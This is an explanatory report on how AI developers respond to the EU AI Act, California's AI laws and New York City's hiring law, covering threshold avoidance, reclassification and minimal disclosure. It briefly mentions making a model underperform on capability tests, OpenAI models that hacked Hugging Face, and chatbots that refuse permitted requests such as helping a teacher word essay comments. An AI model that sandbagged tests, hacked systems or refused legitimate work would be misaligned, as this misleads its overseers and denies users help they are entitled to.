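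A threshold that is too low makes developers spend money testing harmless models, while one that is too high leaves dangerous models untested. If testing is cheap compared with training, a low threshold with light duties just above it is the better choice. Light duties also make the notch smaller. In the invented example, if crossing the threshold cost $200,000 instead of $2 million, it would be worth cutting a training run by at most about 3% to stay below it.

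Under the EU's law, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as subject to the extra duties, and a provider above the threshold can argue for release from them. The state laws have no way to make such corrections in individual cases. California's officials can recommend a new definition after their yearly review, but only the legislature can adopt it. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that would bind all AI companies. Those standards would leave fewer duties for a developer to avoid by staying below the threshold.

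## Changing the legal category of a model, a company or a role

Apart from those triggered by a compute threshold, most duties in the AI Act depend on how the law classifies a product, its uses and its supplier. A company can sometimes change that classification without changing the underlying model, by rewriting a contract or product description or by adding a step to the software.

Yew and colleagues sort these moves into three tiers, according to how much of the Act would still apply if the move worked.

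| Tier | What the company argues | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The product is not an AI system, or has no connection to the EU market | Nothing |
| Exemptions | The product is scientific research or open source | Nothing, or a shorter list of duties |
| Categories | The product, its risk level or the company's role belongs in a lighter class | The lighter duties |

Among the moves in the bottom row are staying under the compute threshold and making a model underperform on capability tests.

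Most of this taxonomy is hypothesis, and Yew and colleagues warn that courts may reject some of the arguments. There has been little chance to test these arguments since. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide last updated in May, reports that European authorities were still dealing with AI mainly through data protection, consumer and competition law. The duties on high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest, so few companies have needed to escape them yet.

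### A human or rule-based layer around the AI

The AI Act's definition of an AI system mainly requires that it run on machines, work with some autonomy, and infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions (marked-up copy of the law in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A recital adds that the definition excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

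Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applicants, which is a high-risk use. The lender could have an employee read each score and make the decision, then argue that the software only gives advice and has no autonomy. Or the model could sort customers into five bands overnight, and a simple program could refuse anyone in the bottom band. The lender would then argue that the program making the decision is ordinary software. Yew and colleagues call this second arrangement "reverse AI-washing", after the habit of marketing ordinary software as AI. Neither arrangement makes the scores fairer. People also tend to trust a machine's advice too much, so the employee may correct few of its mistakes.

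Both arguments are weak under the text. The definition includes "recommendations", so a score is still the output of an AI system even if an employee is free to ignore it. The exclusion for rules covers only rules that people wrote, and nobody wrote the rules that put customers into bands.

A company that puts a human between an AI system and a decision has a better chance of escaping the EU AI Act if that person works outside the EU. The Act covers a foreign company when people use its system's output in the EU. An American insurer could have an employee in Ohio read a model's assessment of a French customer and write their own decision, then argue that only the employee's decision reached France. The stated aim of a recital on foreign providers is to prevent circumvention, but the recital still refers to output "produced by" the system, and no court has ruled on the point. Google tried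 a related argument in the United States, claiming that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply to it because it had processed the photographs on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from the state.

Companies can also lobby for laws that exempt AI when a person is involved in the decision. Yew and colleagues point out that Workday, which makes recruitment software, has proposed policies covering only AI that is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. Under such a rule, a lender's model would fall outside the law if an employee made the final decision.

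### The research and open-source exemptions

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The wording does not clearly exclude commercial laboratories. Yew and colleagues worry that a company could label its work as research, publish nothing useful, and let the resulting models or datasets end up in its products. They cite the precedent of Japan, which for years killed about 330 whales annually under a research exemption in the international whaling rules.

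The exemption covers only models whose sole purpose is research, so it ends once a company puts a model into a product. Calling the product a "research preview", as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in 2022, would not preserve the exemption, because the Act counts any supply in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The exemption therefore mostly postpones the duties. It is harder to stop research datasets from drifting into commercial use, because large companies often lose track of where their data came from.

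The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act removes few duties. Open-source AI systems fall outside the Act unless they are high-risk, engage in a prohibited practice or have transparency duties. A company therefore cannot exempt a CV-ranking tool, which is high-risk, by releasing it as open source. Systems that qualify would have had almost no duties anyway. For general-purpose models, the exemption removes the duties to document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training content, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

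Yew and colleagues expect "open-washing", in which a company claims the open-source exemption but shares little of value, for example by attaching a restrictive licence or withholding documentation. Meta's Llama licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. But Meta introduced this condition in 2023, before the AI Act was final, and probably aimed it at competitors, so it does not count as a reaction to the Act. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a licence that limits the number of users does not qualify as open source, so companies cannot use one to claim the exemption.

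### Selling a high-risk tool as a general-purpose one

Yew and colleagues illustrate the third tier with education. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes software that decides admissions, evaluates what students have learned, assesses what level of education suits them or monitors them for cheating. A company that sells an essay marker must meet all the high-risk requirements. If it instead markets the software as a general-purpose model that is also useful in schools, it could claim that only the lighter duties on models apply.

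They suggest this may already be happening, and cite technologies that companies, including Anthropic, describe as general-purpose and also offer to schools and universities. This is weak evidence of avoidance, because a chatbot that can explain fractions, write code and plan a holiday really is general-purpose, and explaining fractions is not on the list. Stronger evidence would be a company promoting its chatbot for marking exams while denying that it is an educational product. The closest documented case involves a different law. Earkick changed how it described its panda chatbot after Illinois banned AI therapy.

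The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. Marketing a system as general-purpose could therefore lead to a high-risk classification. Excluding the uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples and marketing promote them. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a note by the law firm William Fry, concludes that contractual exclusions alone will not protect companies that sell general office assistants.

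The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission promised a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

The draft could also produce blanket restrictions. A chatbot company that wants to stay out of the high-risk class has to clearly exclude hiring, marking and credit decisions in all its materials, and the simplest way to show that it is serious is to make the chatbot refuse such requests. The chatbot might then also refuse to help a teacher word comments on an essay she has already marked, although the Act would probably allow it.

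### Declaring a listed system not high-risk

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
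- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work, is always high-risk.

The provider assesses its own product against these conditions before any authority has looked at it, so it has an incentive to read them generously. Under the draft guidelines, the conditions should be read narrowly. According to the European Commission, a tool that files school applications by the year group applied for could qualify, but a tool that labels documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" could not, because it makes a judgment that the official may follow. Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system, since the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

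The draft also covers companies that split a product into parts. Suppose a recruitment company sells one module that extracts text from CVs, another that sorts the text under headings and a third that ranks the candidates. The first two might each count as procedural, but the Commission would assess all three as one high-risk system if together they influence who gets the job. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work together.

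A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its reasoning, give it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the registration. Cooley reports that the Parliament and the Council refused and kept a simplified version. The amending regulation no longer requires the entry to include a short summary of the provider's grounds or a list of the countries where the system is available. The entry still names the condition on which the provider relies, so a journalist or a rejected job applicant will be able to see that a company calls its tool "preparatory" but not its reasons for doing so.

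Under Article 80, which the compliance guide *Database registration* summarises, an authority can evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think that the provider has misclassified it. A provider that misclassified a system to get round the requirements can be fined. But the summary of grounds was the part of the database entry most likely to give an authority reason to suspect misclassification.

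Providers can also escape the high-risk duties by putting a system on the market before the duties begin, as long as its design does not change significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Cooley adds that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that sold one copy of its recruitment software in November 2027 could go on selling identical copies for years. This gives the company a reason not to redesign the software substantially, even if doing so would make it fairer.

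### Passing the provider's duties to someone else

Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider. Under Article 25, another company takes over that role if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose a developer sells a general chatbot whose materials consistently say it is not for recruitment. A software company builds a CV-ranking tool on it and becomes the provider of that tool, which is reasonable, since the company chose the purpose and can test the result. But if a bakery with twelve employees asks the chatbot itself to rank applicants, the bakery has changed the purpose and could be treated as the provider. It would then have to set up a risk-management process and write technical documentation for a system whose workings it cannot see.

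Yew and colleagues therefore expect developers to describe the intended uses of their products narrowly. The original provider must normally help the new one with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The July 2026 amendments added a fine for providers that withhold required help. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, the same as for most other breaches. Neither the duty nor the fine applies before December 2027.

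Downstream companies, by contrast, may limit their changes to avoid becoming providers. Yew and colleagues suggest that these companies might guide a model with written prompts instead of fine-tuning it, and argue that prompting is not a "substantial modification". However, the definition does not depend on the technique. It covers any change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, and a prompt can do either. If the provider's assessment foresees a wide range of changes, its customers can change more without becoming providers.

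Companies have already shifted roles in this way under the GDPR, which puts most duties on the "controller" of personal data. Yew and colleagues cite Microsoft, which argued that the school was the controller when faced with a demand to tell students how their data was used.

### Revenue triggers and affiliates

The heaviest duties in the three state laws apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue. A developer can't avoid them by splitting into several companies, because the laws count the revenue of affiliates. California's act defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. If one subsidiary trains the models and has no income, and another sells subscriptions worth $2 billion a year, the $2 billion counts toward the threshold and the duties apply.

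The definition is less clear about investors. A technology company with hundreds of billions of dollars in sales might own a third of a developer with $100 million in sales. The investor's revenue counts only if its stake amounts to control, which the act does not define. A large company that wanted a frontier model without the duties could fund an independent developer and license its model, although it would give up authority over a valuable asset to save a modest sum.

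Holding down revenue is even less attractive. Suppose the duties cost $2 million a year and the developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. Giving up $10 million in sales would cost it as much as complying, so only a company with revenue between $500 million and $510 million would consider it.

A growing company can be temporarily exempt from the heavier duties without reorganising, because the laws classify developers by their revenue in the previous calendar year. If its revenue is $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027, it does not become a large developer until January 2028. Throughout 2027 it owes only the lighter duties, and the states' penalty clauses do not apply to it. No company appears to have reorganised to stay under the $500 million threshold.

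The EU's duties on models have no revenue trigger, but company size affects the fines. Since the 2026 amendments, "small mid-cap" companies, broadly those with fewer than 750 staff and up to €150 million in turnover, face the lower of the two caps on fines for most breaches. A company with a turnover of €140 million could be fined at most €4.2 million (3% of its turnover) while it has 740 employees, and €15 million once it outgrows the category. Ownership also matters, because the EU's general rules on company size require a firm to include all the staff and turnover of companies it controls or that control it, and a proportional share for holdings of 25% to 50%.

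The amendments also made the Commission's AI Office the supervisor of most products built on a general-purpose model if the same corporate group made both. Previously the same company had to have made both, so a group could have had a national authority supervise its chatbot instead by putting the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also avoid rules on selling a model by keeping it for its own use. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models apply only when a provider places the model on the EU market, which by definition does not include the provider's own use. The Act's rules on AI systems do cover systems put into service "for own use", so a company that builds a recruitment tool for its own offices in the EU must meet the high-risk requirements.

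A recital narrows the gap by counting a model as on the market if its developer builds it into a product it sells. The duties do not apply to a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights are unaffected. A developer could argue that this exception covers an unreleased model that writes its code or runs its experiments. If the unreleased model generates training data for a commercial one, the compute used to do so counts towards the commercial model's total, but the developer has no separate duties for the unreleased model.

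The state laws cover more internal use, because they apply to a company that trains a frontier model even if it never releases the model. Large developers must address internal use in their safety frameworks and in their regular summaries to the state. A smaller frontier developer must provide a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, so for its internal models it only has to report incidents.

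The gap matters because a model can do harm before anyone sells it, as the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face did. Developers do keep strong models to themselves, and OpenAI published training results for an unreleased one in November. Their reasons include the cost of serving a large model to the public and the time testing takes. Nobody has shown that a developer kept a model internal to avoid a law.

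### Hiring software in New York City

The best field evidence on self-classification comes from New York's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. The law covers "automated employment decision tools" that employers use to screen or rank candidates. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, women have an "impact ratio" of 0.7.

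The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that happens when the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law does not cover an employer that gives the score a weight of 30% and an interview and a written test 35% each, although the score could still decide many close cases. This is the human layer from Yew and colleagues' first tier, and the law's text allows it.

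For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

An employer whose documents are missing may use no such tool, may use one and have decided that the law does not cover it, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, and since employers have so much discretion over the law's scope, Wright and colleagues do not treat a missing report as proof of non-compliance. The compliance rate depends almost entirely on how many employers used a covered tool, which nobody knows. If half of the 391 employers used one, about 9% of those who should have published an audit did so. If a tenth used one, the figure is about 46%.

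A later state audit suggests that some of the silent employers were simply breaking the law. The New York State Comptroller re-examined 32 companies that the city's enforcement agency had already checked. According to the website *Local Law 144 statistics*, the city had found one problem among them, while the state auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, dates the audit to December 2025 and reports that it called the city's enforcement "ineffective". Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but an employer that doesn't expect to be checked has little reason to worry about them or to devise a legal argument.

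Wright and colleagues also recorded what the search was like for a job applicant. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which presents their findings, concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits, so applicants are unlikely to help the city enforce the law.

New York's experience applies only partly to AI developers. The city places its duties on employers, who buy hiring software and may know little about how it works, while the AI Act places most duties on the companies that make it. The Act will also make some companies' decisions about their legal category public. A New York employer that decides its tool is outside the law files nothing, so nobody can count such decisions. From December 2027, a provider that relies on Article 6(3) will have to register, so researchers will be able to count the declarations and ask about individual ones. They will still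 be unable to count the companies that privately concluded that their product was not on the list or was not an AI system.

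## Disclosure that meets the rule and informs little

A company can accept that a transparency rule covers it and still tell people very little. Critics argue that such rules can even leave outsiders knowing less than before, because companies publish only the minimum, make voluntary promises vaguer once a regulator could enforce them, and run fewer tests if they must report the results.

### Publishing the minimum

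The argument about minimal disclosure has four premises:

1. Revealing how it built a model costs a company something, such as its lead over rivals or a lawsuit.
2. The company can satisfy the law without revealing much.
3. It expects to lose less by saying too little than by saying more.
4. Without the law, it would have said more.

If companies have good reason to say little and the law lets them, their documents will contain little information. But people end up knowing less only if companies would otherwise have said more.

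The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to fill in the same form, a public summary of its training content. Lawmakers wanted the summary to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the form a "common minimal baseline". Open Future, a European policy group that had proposed a stricter version, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission replaced exact dataset sizes with broad ranges. The top range for text starts at 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so a developer that trained on 11 trillion ticks the same box as one that trained on 500 trillion.

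Companies were slow to publish the required summaries of their training content. The duty began in August 2025, but Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI, Google and xAI still had none in March. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are dated 29 and 30 July respectively, a few days before the Commission could start fining providers. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 the previous December.

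Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which keeps a running count of published summaries. The lab had found 39 by 7 August and 80 by December. Over the same period, its list of models that appeared to need a summary but had none grew from 20 to 46. If each summary covers one model, about a third were missing on both dates. The prospect of fines evidently led some companies to publish, but not all.

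In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab uses 242 checks to grade the summaries on transparency (how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is) and usefulness (how easily people can find and understand it). It had graded 64 summaries by December. Ten earned an A or B on both, all from smaller or publicly funded developers such as the French company Pleias. Another 27 got a D+ or worse for usefulness, including every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

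These grades depend on the researchers' own view of what the law is for, and the Lab cannot check a company's statements against the company's data. Some omissions are plain, though. The form asks for the most relevant domain names that the developer's crawlers visited, but the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no provider had named specific websites. Leaving out information the form asks for is closer to breaking the rule than to complying cleverly. The Commission's AI Office is investigating, according to a Euractiv report that the Lab cites.

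The idea that companies would have said more without the law has less support. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* looked at what OpenAI and Google published with new models in late 2025, when the duty applied but nobody could fine them for ignoring it. Both described their training data very briefly, much as they had for earlier models, and gave less information than even a summary graded D+ contains.

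### A thin summary and a detailed one

OpenAI published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 2 September, the day before the model reached the EU market. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, a family of open models. Both use the Commission's form.

| Item on the form | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
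|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | One: Common Crawl, without the version | 18, each with its licence |
| Data from other companies | Yes, from unnamed partners | None |
| Crawler | GPTBot, with its purpose, behaviour and dates | "Yes", with no details |
| Websites crawled | Types of site only | Blank |
| User data | From products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to privacy settings | None |
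| AI-generated data | From GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and unnamed other models | "Yes", with no details |
| Removing illegal content | Measures that "may include" four kinds of filter | A text classifier, with a link to its training data |

OpenAI describes what it got from its partners as "data spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts", which would fit almost any collection of data. By contrast, a former member of the European Parliament can learn from the Swiss entry for one speech dataset, "Large multilingual speech corpus extracted from European Parliament sessions", that the model may have trained on her voice.

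Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, released in dated editions. If OpenAI had said which editions it used, website owners could have checked whether their pages were in them. A rival would probably have gained little from knowing this.

OpenAI's answers are better than the Swiss institute's on two items. OpenAI names its crawler, which a publisher needs to know to keep its pages out of future models. The Swiss institute says that it used crawlers but doesn't name them, and it leaves out the models that generated its synthetic data. The Lab nevertheless gave Apertus 1.5 an A+ for usefulness.

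The comparison is also a little unfair to OpenAI. The Swiss institute trained only on public datasets with permissive licences and plans to publish them all, so it has no partners or secrets to protect. Apertus shows that the form can hold useful detail, but a commercial developer would have more to lose by providing it.

### California's AB 2013

California has a similar law, AB 2013, but it does not prescribe a form. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) counts 12 topics that the summary must cover, including the sources, the number of data points, and whether the data contains copyrighted works or personal information. The law does not exempt small companies.

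At first, the bill would have required more detail. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how legislators responded to industry objections by changing "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary" and allowing rough ranges for the number of data points.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in five short paragraphs. The company says it uses "data that may be protected by copyright and data in the public domain", which covers nearly everything anyone has written. Google posted a similarly brief statement for products ranging from advertising to Gemini. Anthropic gave the most detail of the three and tried to address every topic, but Shen and colleagues think none of the disclosures is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects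 other developers to model their disclosures on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would make this lack of detail standard.

OpenAI disclosed more about its training data under European law than under California's. In Europe, for a single model, it gave size ranges for text, images, audio and video, and named a dataset, a crawler and three models that generated training data. In California it gave none of these names and described size only as "trillions of tokens". The Commission's form probably accounts for much of the difference, and the heavier European fines may account for some. OpenAI also told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but told Europeans that its web data goes back to about March 2013. It may have acquired older pages from an archive, but it does not explain this in either document.

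xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that the state is taking its property and compelling its speech, contrary to the Fifth and First Amendments. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later. Meanwhile xAI has posted a summary of its own, in broad categories.

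The lawsuit may encourage vague disclosure even if xAI loses. California's lawyers argue that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a secret it would have to publish. After arguing this in court, the state would find it awkward to prosecute a company because its disclosure was too general. If xAI wins, the damage could be much wider. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks other developers could reuse its arguments, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear for disclosure laws across the country.

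### Why developers say little

Trade secrecy is the developers' best reason for disclosing little. A list of sources and proportions would help a rival build a similar dataset, and xAI argues that even a partial list could tip off competitors. This justifies withholding the full list, but hardly justifies withholding which edition of a public archive a developer used. Security can also be a good reason, since someone who knows exactly which small websites a developer copies could plant misleading text on them. It is a better reason for withholding details of safeguards against misuse, and the state laws on frontier models allow redactions for that.

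Litigation probably matters more than either. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly copying its users' comments, and the AI Accountability Lab found no mention of the websites concerned in Anthropic's EU summary. Naming them would have given the other side evidence. Anthropic agreed that year to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors over pirated books. A disclosure that raised the chance of another settlement of that size by one percentage point would cost a developer $15 million on average. The Californian consumer law that would probably be used to enforce AB 2013 has a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, which would total $2.5 million if a court counted each of 1,000 users as a separate violation.

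Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure rule. This explains the silence but does not excuse it, because one reason for requiring the European summary was to help copyright holders bring claims.

American food labels are an older example of weak enforcement. Shen and colleagues report that when the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up such sampling. Statements about training data are harder to check than vitamin content, because nobody can reliably work out from a finished model what data it was trained on.

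### Promises that become enforceable

Before California passed SB 53, a developer could break its own safety policy without legal consequences. The state can now fine large frontier developers that do not follow the framework they publish. Each company writes its own framework, and a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. One argument is that companies will therefore replace precise promises with vague ones, and the public will lose the standards it once held them to.

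Companies can rewrite their frameworks, though SB 53 requires them to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. They can also keep the enforceable promises in a separate document. Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The separation protects Anthropic if it falls short of the policy, but also lets it keep promising more than the law requires.

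It is harder to show that the law causes dilution. In April 2025, five months before the governor signed SB 53, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. The timing fits the argument, but Anthropic said that pausing alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. A company that feared liability might well say the same, but competition is enough to explain both changes.

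The first alleged breach of SB 53 depended on how to read vague wording in OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required. The framework calls for safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research if the model poses a high cybersecurity risk, and this one did. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, but also that the wording was "ambiguous". In its safety report for the model, OpenAI had said the safeguards were needed only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods.

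OpenAI adopted that wording before SB 53 existed, so the ambiguity was not a response to the law. It may still be a good defence, and if it is, other developers will have a reason to copy it. California's attorney general would not say whether he was investigating, and his office does not appear to have announced a finding or a penalty by December 2026. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it.

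OpenAI faced a second dispute after its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states have asked the company to account for the incident. Their request for information is not a finding under SB 53, whose compute threshold may have excluded the models.

### The European code of practice

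The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a voluntary code explaining how to meet them. The code came out in July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Push Back at a Crucial Time* reports that Google's Kent Walker called the draft code a "step in the wrong direction" and that companies disliked its provisions on copyright and independent testing. Google still signed the final version, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

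A company that refuses to sign the code must still meet all of the Act's duties and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means. The Commission suggests comparing the company's measures with those in the code and explaining the gaps, and warns it to expect more requests for information. Signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow the code, and it may take their commitments into account when setting a fine. By refusing, Meta kept the freedom to choose its own methods but took on more work to justify them.

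Whether a company signed the code is a poor guide to how much it reveals publicly. Most of the code's documentation goes to regulators and business customers, and the public summary is compulsory whether or not a company signs. Meta did not sign and Anthropic did, but their summaries for Muse Spark and Claude Opus 5 got the same grades, a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. xAI did not sign the transparency chapter, but its summary for Grok 4.5 got a C for usefulness. The Swiss institute, which wrote one of the best summaries, reported that it had not signed.

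### Testing less

A disclosure rule could also discourage companies from finding things out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a serious fault, which the company would save $10 million by fixing early. The test is worth

0.2 × 10 − 1 = $1 million.

If the company had to publish the fault, and this cost it $8 million in lost customers and legal claims, the test would be worth

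0.2 × (10 − 8) − 1 = −$0.6 million,

and the company would be better off not running it. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). In their model, compulsory disclosure gives consumers more of what companies already know, but companies may learn more if they can keep bad news quiet. The effect disappears if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they were careless, because they then gain nothing from hiding a risk.

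For AI, the argument depends on developers being free not to test. The EU requires them to test models with systemic risk. The state laws are looser. They require a large developer to assess catastrophic risk but let it choose its methods, so it could run fewer or easier tests and summarise them accurately.

It also assumes that publishing a bad result harms the company more than the test benefits it. Developers need many of these tests to make a product that works and to satisfy business customers. Under the state laws, they report on internally used models to officials, which should harm them less than telling the public. OpenAI published the high cyber rating for GPT-5.3-Codex, but that rating allowed the Midas Project to allege a breach, and a cautious lawyer might conclude that a company is safer without such a rating.

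Nobody appears to have measured whether developers test less because of these laws. To find out, a researcher would need to know how many tests companies ran before and after the laws took effect, including those they never published.

### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the longest-running measure of how much developers reveal. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about how it built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), published that December.

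The decline came too early to blame on most of the laws. The AI Act's duties on models had applied for only a few months by then, without fines, and neither SB 53 nor AB 2013 had taken effect. Developers might have become more guarded in anticipation, but they also faced growing commercial pressure and more copyright claims.

The 2025 Index also asked new questions and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI. Its 13 companies averaged 40. Without the two lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney, which got 14 each, the average would have been about 45, so they account for only about 5 points of the 18-point drop. The new questions could account for more of it.

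Companies under the same laws also scored very differently, with IBM getting 95. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as high as the rest on disclosing how they built their models. Business customers ask about this before they buy. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, attributes the pattern mainly to how much each company chooses to value transparency.

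Legal duties have most clearly produced new information from the companies that scored lowest. In 2025 xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about the data behind their models, according to Stanford HAI. By December 2026 both had published EU summaries. Midjourney's summary got a D for transparency, and xAI's two got a C and a C+. Google has acknowledged under AB 2013 that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute, however, was voluntary.

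### The precedent of consent banners

Researchers have measured formal compliance much more thoroughly for cookie consent pop-ups. EU law already required consent for most cookies before 2018, when the GDPR tightened the definition so that consent has to be informed, freely given and shown by a clear action. Martin Degeling and colleagues checked popular websites in every EU country and found that the share with a cookie notice rose from 46% in January 2018 to 62% after the GDPR took effect that May.

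In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined the cookie banners on 680 popular British websites. Only 11.8% of the sites met three basic conditions: visitors had to agree by a clear action, refusing was as easy as accepting, and no boxes were ticked in advance. In an experiment with 40 people, moving the refuse button off the first screen raised the share who consented by 22 to 23 percentage points. In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (2020), Célestin Matte and colleagues tested 560 European websites and found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them. A few sites recorded consent from visitors who had refused.

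Many of those sites were breaking the law, so the banners are partly an example of weak enforcement. In January 2022, the French data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Google added a "Reject all" button in Europe that spring. The AI Office will have a harder job than the French authority did, because anyone can count the clicks on a banner, but only the company that crawled a website can tell that it is missing from a training summary.

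## Writing rules that anticipate these responses

Google gave Europeans a "Reject all" button only after it was fined, almost four years after the GDPR took effect. Lawmakers could avoid some of these late fixes by predicting companies' responses when they draft a law. Existing laws contain tools against most of these responses.

| Response | Tools | Laws that use at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Staying below a threshold | Cumulative counting, graduated duties, presumptions with a power to designate, regular updating, company-based triggers | AI Act, Articles 51 and 52; the state laws on frontier models |
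| Changing category | Anti-circumvention clauses, outside assessment | Digital Markets Act, Article 13; New York City's Local Law 144 |
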